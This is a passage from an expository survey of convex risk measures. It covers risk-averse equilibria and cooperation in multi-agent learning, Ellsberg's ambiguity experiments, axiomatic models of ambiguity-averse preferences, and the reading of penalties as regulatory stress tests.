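In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, which makes equilibria much easier to compute. Risk aversion can remove this property. In an example from Mazumdar and colleagues, two players each choose option 1 or option 2, and the second player pays the first player 1 if their choices match. Suppose the first player has aggregate entropic risk with θ = 10, the second has aggregate entropic risk with θ = 1, and the second chooses option 1 with probability 0.3.

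If the first player raises their probability of option 1 from 0.2 to 0.4, their expected payoff falls from 0.62 to 0.54. But their average payoffs against the second player's two options change from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.6), so their payoff depends less on what the second player does. The first player's risk therefore falls from −0.320 to −0.493. The second player expects to pay less, and their risk also falls, from 0.632 to 0.559. Both players consider themselves better off, so algorithms that rely on opposed interests no longer apply.

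### Adding the adversaries as players

Mazumdar and colleagues get around this by treating the adversaries as players in their own right. A game between two people becomes a game with four participants. Player i chooses πᵢ to minimize

Jᵢ = expected loss under πᵢ and pᵢ − Dᵢ(pᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + εᵢν(πᵢ),

and adversary i chooses pᵢ to minimize

J̄ᵢ = −(expected loss under πᵢ and pᵢ) + Dᵢ(pᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − ξᵢν(π₋ᵢ).

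The last term is included for the proof and does not affect the adversary's choice, because the adversary has no control over it. If we ignore the adversaries, an equilibrium of the enlarged game gives an equilibrium of the original game, and every equilibrium of the original game arises this way.

Adding the two losses gives

Jᵢ + J̄ᵢ = εᵢν(πᵢ) − ξᵢν(π₋ᵢ).

The payoffs cancel, so each player is in a nearly zero-sum contest with their own adversary, and the two players affect each other only through the penalties.

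The parameter ξᵢ is the smallest number for which Dᵢ(p, π) − ξᵢν(π) is concave in π for every p. For the entropic penalty KL(p, π)/θ and the log barrier, the part that depends on π is the sum over actions of (ξ − p/θ) log π. This sum is concave if no coefficient is negative, and since p can be as large as 1, the smallest ξ that works is 1/θ. The reversed relative entropy combined with logit noise also gives ξ = 1/θ. The most familiar pairing, entropic risk with logit noise, has no finite ξ when probabilities can approach zero, so the theorem does not cover it.

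For two players, the condition for computability is

ε₁/ξ₁ ≥ ξ₂/ε₂, or equivalently ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂.

If this condition holds, the players can find an equilibrium by no-regret learning. A learning rule has no regret if its long-run average loss is no higher than that of the best fixed strategy against the same opponents. Simple rules such as gradient descent can achieve this when losses are convex. If every player uses such a rule, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint strategies that no player would abandon in advance for a fixed strategy. In most games this is a weak requirement, because it allows the players' choices to be correlated and may even allow actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

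In the enlarged game, the averages of the participants' strategies are enough to form an equilibrium. The proof compares the average loss over the record of play with the loss when everyone uses their average strategy:

1. For a fixed strategy of one participant, that participant's loss is concave in the strategies of the others. This uses joint convexity of the penalties and the choice of ξ. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the others' varying play with its average can only raise the loss from any fixed strategy.
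2. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no fixed strategy beats the participant's average loss. The average loss is therefore at most the loss from any fixed strategy against the others' averages. In particular, it is at most the loss when everybody uses their average.
3. Give the first player and adversary a weight of ξ₂/(ε₁ + ξ₂), and the second pair the remaining weight. The payoffs and the terms in ν(π₁) cancel from the weighted sum of losses, and what remains is ν(π₂) times (ε₁ε₂ − ξ₁ξ₂)/(ε₁ + ξ₂).
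4. Under the condition, this coefficient is not negative, so the weighted sum is convex. Its average over the record is then at least its value at the average strategies. Since step 2 gives the opposite inequality for each participant, all of them must be equalities, and nobody can gain by leaving the average strategies.

With ξ = 1/θ, the condition becomes (ε₁θ₁)(ε₂θ₂) ≥ 1. It does not depend on the payoffs, so it can be checked before the game is known. Two players with θ = 0.5 need ε = 2. A logit player with that much noise chooses an action worth 1 more than the alternative only 62 per cent of the time. More risk-averse players need less noise. The problem is easy when θ is very large, because each player prepares for the worst the opponent could do and can ignore what the opponent is likely to do. It is also easy when ε is very large, because strategies then hardly depend on payoffs.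 A Nash equilibrium corresponds to both parameters going to zero, outside the region where the theorem applies, so the theorem covers a different problem from the hard one of finding a Nash equilibrium.

The requirement is stricter with more players, because each player's noise must be at least the sum of the others' ξ values. For five players with θ = 0.5, this means ε = 8. The action-dependent form also needs stronger conditions. For games played over a fixed number of stages, Mazumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last stage and solve one such game in each state. In one of their simulations, two agents crossed a grid beside a cliff, and the more cautious agent stayed so far from the other that it did not reach its goal.

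### Thirteen laboratory games

Mazumdar and colleagues compared the computable equilibria with human behaviour in 13 experimental games, each with two players and two actions per player. Twelve of the games came from Selten and Chmura (2008) and one from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003). In the 2003 game, each player has a safe action and a risky one. The row player gets 200 or 160 from the safe action and 370 or 10 from the risky one. For every game, the researchers found values of ε and θ that satisfy their condition and reproduce the average play to within 1 per cent.

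This fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model has four parameters, chosen separately for each game, to match an average play of only two numbers, one frequency for each player. Repeated runs of the algorithm also differed by about 2 per cent, more than the reported error of the fit. The averages would also be the same whether everyone mixed or half the people always chose one action and half the other.

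The exercise establishes that the condition allows behaviour that people actually show, which was the main purpose. Testing whether people are risk-averse in this way would require estimating θ and ε in some games and using the same values to predict play in others. Mazumdar and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Goeree and co-authors in which a model with both risk aversion and noise predicted play better than a model with only one of them.

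### Uniqueness and convergence

The 2024 theorem does not say that the equilibrium is unique. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, studied uniqueness through monotonicity. Let z list the strategies of all four participants and let F(z) list the gradient of each participant's loss with respect to their own strategy. The enlarged game is strictly monotone if

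(z − z′) · (F(z) − F(z′)) > 0

for any two different z and z′. At an equilibrium z, no participant can reduce their loss by moving toward z′, so (z′ − z) · F(z) is at least 0. If z′ is also an equilibrium, the same holds with the roles exchanged. Adding the two inequalities contradicts strict monotonicity, so there cannot be two equilibria. The payoffs again drop out, because a player and their adversary have opposite payoff terms.

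If the left-hand side is at least α times the squared distance between z and z′, the game is strongly monotone. An error of at most d in each payoff then moves the equilibrium by at most 2(√n₁ + √n₂)d/α, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of actions available to the two players.

The 2026 paper gives the two players different weights in the monotonicity condition, which weakens the requirement to 16ε₁ε₂θ₁θ₂ > 1. If both players have θ = 0.5, each needs only ε > 0.5, a quarter of the earlier threshold. The result covers the same two pairings of penalty and noise as before.

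Games that continue indefinitely are harder. Zhang and Mazumdar replace the expected future value in the Bellman equation with the value of the equilibrium in the next state, and look for conditions under which repeated substitution converges. The 2025 theorem assumes that the game is strongly monotone and that the penalty is a distance satisfying the triangle inequality. No symmetric distance can meet both assumptions, because strong monotonicity requires a strongly convex penalty. Such a penalty would put the midpoint of two distributions less than half their distance from each end, so the path through the midpoint would be shorter than the direct distance, which violates the triangle inequality. The 2026 paper repeats this case but adds one that works, relative entropy with a log barrier. In both cases the discount factor must be below a threshold, so the guarantee applies only when players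 give the future limited weight.

The 2026 algorithm is another actor-critic method that learns from experience. The critic usually learns faster in such methods, but here the actor does, so that the strategies stay close to the equilibrium for the current value estimates. In the inspection game, ordinary gradient descent without risk aversion or noise did not converge. At ε = 0.2 it converged, and did so faster for larger θ.

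Zhang and Mazumdar also trained two simulated agents to chase a third whose behaviour was fixed. Over five runs, the risk-averse method earned an average reward of 36.74 with a standard deviation of 2.65. Two standard methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, earned 35.50 and 30.20, with standard deviations of 4.91 and 9.53. With so few runs, the risk-averse method's average is hard to distinguish from MAPPO's, and the clearer difference is that its rewards varied less. Some of the experiments used parameters outside the theorem's conditions, so the theorem cannot explain all of the improvement.

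### Stability with estimated payoffs

Gonzales and colleagues study games too large for a table of states, where a learning algorithm has to estimate payoffs from features of each state. Small errors in these estimates can change a Nash equilibrium abruptly. A perfect maximizer always chooses an action estimated to be 0.001 better than the alternative, but never chooses it if the estimate changes to 0.001 worse. With the same change, a logit player with noise of 0.5 goes from choosing the action 50.05 per cent of the time to 49.95 per cent. Gonzales and colleagues prove that the risk-averse equilibrium changes at most in proportion to the error in the estimates, and that the algorithm does not have to solve each stage of the game as accurately when players are more risk-averse.

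Several existing notions of robust equilibrium are special cases of this framework. For example, if the penalty is zero for strategies near the opponents' actual ones and infinite for all others, each player solves a distributionally robust problem. In the reported experiments, agents trained under this framework performed about as well as Nash-based agents when paired with their training partners, and more reliably when paired with unfamiliar ones.

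These papers use ε in opposite ways. For Mazumdar and colleagues, a larger ε means more noise, but Gonzales and colleagues divide by ε, so a larger value means more precise play. An ε of 0.2 in one paper corresponds to 5 in the other.

The same group applied the idea to training language models on human preferences in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from a game in which two models answer the same prompt and each tries to give the preferred answer, then replaces the average probability of winning with a risk measure. Translation invariance ensures that both players face the same risk-adjusted payoffs up to a constant, so a single model can still train against itself even though the game is no longer constant-sum in the usual sense. In the group's tests, safety improved without a significant drop in how often people's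 preferences favoured the model.

### Free-riding

When a team shares a reward but each member bears the burden of their own effort, some members may leave the work to others. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that risk aversion can reduce this. In their simplest example, two players each decide whether to contribute. Both receive 1 if at least one of them contributes, and a player who contributes loses 0.4. With logit noise of ε = 0.2 and no risk aversion, the game has three equilibria. In one, each player contributes 56 per cent of the time. In the other two, one player contributes 88 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent.

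A risk-averse player worries that the partner will contribute less than usual, which makes leaving the work to the partner less attractive. With aggregate entropic risk, the two unequal equilibria disappear when θ reaches about 0.83, and both players then contribute about 60 per cent of the time. More generally, Qu and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games, if θ exceeds a constant divided by δ², the players' expected costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium.

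Equal effort can lower the players' total payoff. Their expected payoffs are about 0.55 and 0.83 in the unequal equilibrium, but 0.60 each in the equal one. Equal effort has an advantage when players meet new partners. Two habitual free-riders succeed only 35 per cent of the time, while two habitual contributors waste effort. If people from the unequal equilibrium are paired at random, their average payoff is 0.57, slightly less than the 0.60 that the risk-averse players get with equal effort.

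Caution can sometimes improve the outcome even with a familiar partner. In one example, two robots push an object toward a target at distance a. Both incur a penalty of half the squared distance by which they miss, and each incurs a further penalty of half the square of its own force. Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of a/3, which is too little, because it ignores how its effort benefits the other. With entropic risk, each robot's imagined adversary makes its partner weaker, and the average force rises to a/(3 − θε/2). (The printed formula omits the factor of one half.) Each robot's expected payoff is highest at θε = 1 and falls below its risk-neutral level once θε exceeds about 1.7.

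For larger problems, Qu and colleagues train a separate adversary network for each agent. The adversary is trained to reduce the agent's reward, with a penalty for departing from the real partner's current behaviour, and the agent learns by playing with the adversary. They compared this method with independent PPO, a standard method in which agents learn side by side, giving both methods the same number of interactions.

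In a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, one agent trained with independent PPO always stood still while the other did the work. The risk-averse agents shared the work, earned higher rewards and kept their performance with new partners. In a chasing game they did slightly worse with their training partners but better with new ones. In another experiment, pairs of small language models solved school mathematics problems, then revised their answers after reading each other's. The proportion of problems that both models answered correctly rose for every pair, with the smallest gain from 0.605 to 0.622 and the largest from 0.711 to 0.848. The original computability theorem covers none of these experiments, because the two games pair entropic risk with entropy-based noise and the language-model experiment has no noise term.

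### When caution harms cooperation

In other games, caution prevents cooperation. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both go after it, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing. A risk-neutral hunter goes for the stag if the partner does so with probability above 0.75. With entropic risk and θ = 1, the required probability rises to 0.97. During training, partners are still experimenting and rarely choose stag that reliably, so cautious agents may settle for hares and never learn to hunt together. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite this problem, known as relative overgeneralization, as a reason to doubt risk aversion in cooperative tasks.

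Whether caution helps seems to depend on how the players' efforts combine. The robots' efforts are substitutes, so pushing harder becomes more valuable when the partner pushes less, and a robot that imagines a weak partner puts in more effort. The hunters' efforts are complements, since going after the stag is pointless if the partner does not, so a hunter who imagines an unreliable partner cooperates less. Qu and colleagues prove that shared reward rises with risk aversion, but they assume a quadratic reward in which efforts are substitutes, and they acknowledge that caution can lower performance in other settings.

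Zhang and co-authors propose reversing the adversary's aim. In their method the imagined change of probabilities is favourable, and the value of a position is

max over Q of { E_Q[X] − D(Q,P) }.

This is the convex risk measure applied to −X, so the dual representation still holds. With relative entropy it equals (1/θ) log E_P[exp(θX)], the best-case value that appeared earlier under negative risk aversion. At θ = 1, a hunter who evaluates the stag this way pursues it if the partner does so with probability above 0.36. Early failures therefore discourage the agents less, giving them more time to discover that hunting together is worthwhile. In tests on cooperative tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents using their method coordinated more reliably than agents using risk-neutral learning or earlier optimistic rules of thumb.

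Optimism lowers the hunter's average payoff if the partner is unreliable. With a partner who hunts stag half the time, the optimistic hunter averages 2 instead of the 3 that a hare would bring. The method also models all agents as changing their behaviour together, because optimizing separate changes for each agent is generally intractable, and it assumes that all agents receive identical rewards. In the contribution game with private costs, optimism about the partner would encourage free-riding, since a player who expects the other to do the work has less reason to contribute.

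## Whether the adversary expresses doubt or dislike of risk

Anyone whose choices follow a convex risk measure behaves as if an adversary chose the probabilities, but the theorem does not explain why. One person may avoid the position X = (2, 0, −4) because they doubt that the bad outcome has a probability of only 0.2. Another may accept that probability but dislike large losses. Better evidence that the probability is 0.2 would give the first person a reason to take the position, but would not give the second person one. Economists have tried to separate the two motives by studying choices between bets with known and unknown probabilities.

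### Ellsberg's urns

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed axioms for rational choice. If people obey them, their choices reveal a probability for every event, and they maximize expected utility under those probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described bets for which many people's choices reveal no such probabilities.

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 by betting correctly on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the urn with the known proportion. If they maximized expected utility, they would have to believe red and black each have a probability below 0.5 in the second urn, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Letting people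 first draw one red and one black ball from the unknown urn hardly changes these preferences.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the same as the first, except that both also pay if the ball is yellow. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that the choice between two bets not depend on what they pay in outcomes where they pay the same. Comparing only the largest losses does not explain the choices either, because all four bets pay nothing at worst.

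Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for situations where information is too scarce, unreliable or conflicting to give much confidence in any one estimate of the probabilities. He presented the bets to colleagues and let them reconsider their choices. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed the axioms, but several others, including Savage himself, chose to keep violating them. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. A convex risk measure cannot describe this minority, because the adversary would have to choose probabilities in their favor.

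### Weakening the independence axiom

Most later models use Anscombe and Aumann's setting, in which the payoff in each outcome may itself be a lottery with known probabilities. In an equal mix of two positions, a fair coin decides which one pays. Expected utility rests on the independence axiom: if someone prefers one position to another, mixing both with the same third position, in the same proportion, does not change the preference.

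Ellsberg's two urns show how independence can fail. Someone may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in an urn with unknown proportions of each. By independence, an equal mixture of the two bets should be worth as much as either. But the mixture hedges against the unknown proportions, because it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. It is therefore as good as a bet on the urn known to be half red and half black, which most people prefer to either original bet.

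Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, therefore require independence only when the third position is a sure one, which cannot serve as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which a mixture of two equally good positions is at least as good as either. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the person maximizes

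min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[u(X)],

where u is a utility function and 𝒬 is a closed, convex set of distributions. This is −ρ(u(X)) for a coherent risk measure ρ, so the penalty is 0 on 𝒬 and infinite elsewhere. If 𝒬 allows probabilities of red between 0.4 and 0.6, a person with linear utility values either bet on the unknown urn at $40 and the equal mixture at $50.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, weaken independence further. If two positions are both mixed with a sure one in a fixed proportion, replacing that sure position by another must not change the ranking. Changing the proportion may do so. The result is variational preferences,

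min over Q of { E_Q[u(X)] + α(Q) },

where α is convex and lower semicontinuous and has a minimum of zero. Now ρ can be any convex risk measure with ρ(0) = 0. With the entropic penalty at θ = 0.5 and linear utility, a person prefers nothing to X but prefers a tenth of X to nothing. Since a tenth of X is equivalent to a mixture of X and nothing, this reversal violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom and satisfies the weaker one.

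Translation invariance now concerns utility instead of money, so raising the utility of every outcome by the same amount never changes a choice. *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion* (Xue, 2012) relaxes this condition to describe people who become more willing to bear uncertainty as they grow richer. Variational preferences are the special case in which wealth does not affect this willingness.

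Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent came to the subject from macroeconomics. A central bank, for instance, has a model of the economy that it does not fully trust, and wants a policy that also works reasonably well if a nearby model is the correct one. Their multiplier preferences use the penalty KL(Q,P)/θ, where P is the partly trusted model. The name refers to the Lagrange multiplier that connects this penalty to a fixed limit on relative entropy.

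*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) derives the relative entropy penalty from axioms that do not refer to relative entropy. (Its θ is the inverse of the one used here.) If at least three disjoint events matter to the person, the only variational preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle are multiplier preferences. Infinite spaces also require a continuity condition. The sure-thing principle makes the contributions of different outcomes add up, so the person ranks positions by E_P[φ(u(X))] for some increasing function φ. Translation invariance then forces φ to be linear or exponential, as in de Finetti's result on certainty equivalents.

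| Preferences | What remains of independence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | the full axiom | 0 at P, ∞ elsewhere |
| Maxmin | mixing with a sure position never changes a ranking | 0 on a set, ∞ elsewhere |
| Variational | in a mixture of fixed proportions, changing the sure position never changes a ranking | any convex, lower semicontinuous function with minimum 0 |
| Multiplier | the variational condition and the sure-thing principle | KL(Q,P)/θ |

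Since Ellsberg's three-colour choices violate the sure-thing principle, multiplier preferences cannot explain them if the outcomes are the three colours. With equal reference probabilities, the person would be indifferent between red and black. Multiplier preferences do explain the choices if the outcomes are instead the possible contents of the urn and the draw is a lottery with known odds. Suppose the 60 other balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal reference probability, and the prize has a utility of 1. At θ = 1, a bet on red is worth 0.333 and a bet on black 0.279, while a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 0.667 and one on "red or yellow" 0.612. The predictions therefore depend on which probabilities the modeller lets the adversary change.

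### Choices that cannot reveal doubt

With a single source of uncertainty and a fixed P, the entropic penalty creates an identification problem. One person has linear utility and guards against errors in P with θ = 0.5. Another trusts P completely and has the utility function −exp(−x/2). As shown earlier, the two rank all positions in the same way. Mixed cases also exist. Someone with θ = 0.5 and the utility function

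u(x) = −2 log(1 + exp(−x/2))

ranks positions by the average of −exp(−u(X)/2), which is −1 − E_P[exp(−X/2)], so this person makes the same choices too. Collecting more choices of the same kind cannot show which description is correct.

Other penalties produce choices that expected utility cannot explain, but these choices do not prove doubt either, because people can violate expected utility even when they know the probabilities. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people give extra weight to a small known chance of winning nothing when the alternative is a certain prize. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, model this with a person who considers a set of distortions of the known probabilities and always uses the worst one. Average value at risk can also express dislike of risk without doubt. Someone who applies it to a fair roulette wheel may know the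 odds and still care mainly about the worst results.

Evidence for doubt has to come from people treating equally likely events differently. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences*, Strzalecki considers people with variational preferences who assign a single probability to each event and care only about the resulting distribution of prizes. If they satisfy independence for bets on even one event, such as a coin toss, they must maximize expected utility for all bets.

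### Comparing two sources of uncertainty

Ellsberg's urns provide the comparison that is needed. The adversary can change the odds of the unknown urn but not those of the known one, so bets on the known urn reveal the utility function alone. Once that function is known, the value of a bet on the unknown urn determines θ. The following people all value a $100 bet on the unknown urn at $40:

| Person | Value of a bet on the known urn | Value of a bet on the unknown urn |
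|---|---|---|
| Neutral toward risk, doubts the odds | $50 | $40 |
| Averse to risk, no doubt | $40 | $40 |
| Some of each | $45 | $40 |

For the first person, θ is about 0.0082 per dollar. The second has exponential utility with the same parameter. If the third has a utility function like the mixed one above, suitably scaled, all three make identical choices among bets on the unknown urn, whatever the prizes. Telling them apart requires bets on the known urn. Strzalecki suggests measuring θ with simple experiments of this kind and comparing the results with the values macroeconomists use to fit their models.

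The method also works without objective odds, using two subjective sources of uncertainty such as the weather and a football match. Suppose someone is indifferent between two bets on the weather, and weakly prefers to let the match decide which of them pays. This preference serves as uncertainty aversion. With further axioms, it again gives multiplier preferences, in which the adversary can change only the probabilities of the weather.

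But a difference between the sources still has two explanations. Strzalecki (2013) distinguishes models with imprecise beliefs, represented by sets of distributions, from models with precise beliefs but different attitudes to risk and ambiguity. Multiplier preferences fit both descriptions. The person may be considering other distributions, or may use a 50–50 estimate for both urns and apply an extra layer of risk aversion, φ, to the unknown one. Both descriptions imply the same choices, even across the two urns, so the experiment can show that someone treats the unknown urn more cautiously, but not why. Asking for their estimates, or giving them more information about the urn, might help distinguish the two explanations.

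### How much doubt is reasonable

Strzalecki's theorem partly answers the common criticism that P and θ are arbitrary, because a person's choices determine P uniquely, and determine θ once the scale of utility is fixed. For instance, someone who is indifferent between betting on either colour in the unknown urn has reference probabilities of one half each. This helps an economist describe behaviour, but it doesn't help a bank decide which P to use.

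For θ, Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend detection error probabilities. The idea is to guard only against models that the available data could easily fail to distinguish from P. For the entropic penalty, the worst-case distribution Q* satisfies

log(Q*/P) = θ(−X − ρ(X)).

A statistician comparing likelihoods therefore chooses Q* over P exactly when the average recorded loss exceeds the entropic risk. In the running example, suppose there are 20 independent records and that P and Q* are equally likely to have produced them. At θ = 0.1, the statistician picks the wrong distribution about 30 per cent of the time. At θ = 0.5, the error rate is below 1 per cent, so this much caution guards against a distribution that the statistician would almost certainly have detected from the records.

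This check is useful, but someone still has to decide how high the error rate should be, and the appropriate θ depends on the size of the position. The check also doesn't help with rare disasters, which may be missing from both P and the records.

### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, including aversion to information. In the three-colour urn, for example, a maxmin person with linear utility might allow every possible division of the black and yellow balls. That person values "black or yellow" at $67 and "red or yellow" at $33, and so plans to take the first bet.

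Now suppose someone will announce whether the ball is yellow before the person chooses. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the person updates every distribution in the set. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3, so the person switches to "red or yellow". Someone who foresees this switch would pay up to $33 not to hear the announcement, because hearing it would leave them with a bet worth $33 instead of $67.

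One reply is to evaluate the problem backwards, as with nested risk measures. The adversary can then choose the probability of yellow separately from the odds of red against black, so "black or yellow" is worth nothing and "red or yellow" is still worth $33. The person chooses "red or yellow" from the start and never switches. But the announcement reduces the value of the best available bet from $67 to $33, so the aversion to information remains.

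Another reply is to stick to the original plan. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the person bets on black if yellow would have paid $100, and on red if it would have paid nothing. The choice therefore depends on a prize that can no longer be won. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a similar complaint about sensitivity to sunk costs.

Multiplier preferences avoid these problems for bets on a single source because they agree with expected utility there, and free information never hurts an expected-utility maximizer. The problems can return when a person combines sources, such as the urn's contents and the draw. Psychologists can treat this aversion to information as a prediction and test it. It is a more serious objection to maxmin preferences as advice, although the Bayesian alternative also has a drawback, since it requires a precise probability even when there is little evidence for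 one. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys models for beliefs that no single prior can express and discusses how to update them.

### Why the worst case is not a belief

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also question whether the mathematical objects that this literature calls beliefs are really beliefs. The worst-case distribution clearly is not, because it changes with the position, and a person's opinion of how likely an outcome is should not depend on which side of a bet they are offered. In the running example with θ = 0.5, the worst-case probability of the third outcome is 0.753 for X and 0.016 for the opposite position, −X = (−2, 0, 4).

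The penalty function is a better candidate, since it is the same for every position. But it can combine information with attitude, and Maccheroni and co-authors interpret it as capturing attitudes to ambiguity. Ellsberg proposed a rule that shows the difficulty. It values a bet at a weighted average of the expected payoff under the person's best estimate and the lowest expected payoff over all distributions they consider reasonable. Suppose someone thinks the unknown urn could contain any proportion of red balls, but gives a weight of 0.8 to an estimate of one half. A bet on red is then worth 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $0 = $40.

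A maxmin person who is certain that the proportion lies between 0.4 and 0.6 also values the bet at $40, and the two people agree about every other bet on the urn. The maxmin person is well informed and extremely cautious. The other person knows almost nothing and is only mildly cautious, so the set from 0.4 to 0.6 does not describe what that person believes.

### Penalties as stress tests

A supervisor setting capital requirements does not need to settle what the adversary reveals about anyone's mind. Föllmer and Weber describe the distributions in the dual representation as stress tests. A position is acceptable exactly when

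E_Q[−X] ≤ α(Q) for every distribution Q.

Each distribution is a test, and its penalty is the largest average loss that the supervisor tolerates in that test. With entropic risk at θ = 0.5, an acceptable position must at least break even on average under P. It may lose up to 0.248 on average under (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and up to 3.219 if the third outcome is certain. X fails the last two tests, with average losses of 1 and 4. It exceeds the limit by the most under the worst-case distribution, where its average loss is 2.826 and the limit is 1.478. Adding the difference, 1.348, in capital is just enough to pass that test, and the position then passes all the others.

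This interpretation answers the objection about beliefs, because a supervisor can require a bank to survive a scenario without thinking it likely. It also makes the choice of P and the penalty easier to debate, since a bank can see how much loss the rule allows in each scenario and argue that a particular allowance is too small. Regulators already use alternative models in a related way. After the financial crisis, revisions to the Basel banking rules introduced "Stressed Value at Risk", which is based on data and simulations from periods of severe financial stress.

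The objections about changing plans still apply. A bank that meets today's tests may face a different ranking of its positions tomorrow, as the coin-toss example with average value at risk showed, and the supervisor has to decide whether that is acceptable. Stress tests also require someone to set an allowance for each scenario, and a supervisor may reasonably consider more than plausibility, such as by setting a strict allowance for an unlikely scenario because the damage would spread to other banks.
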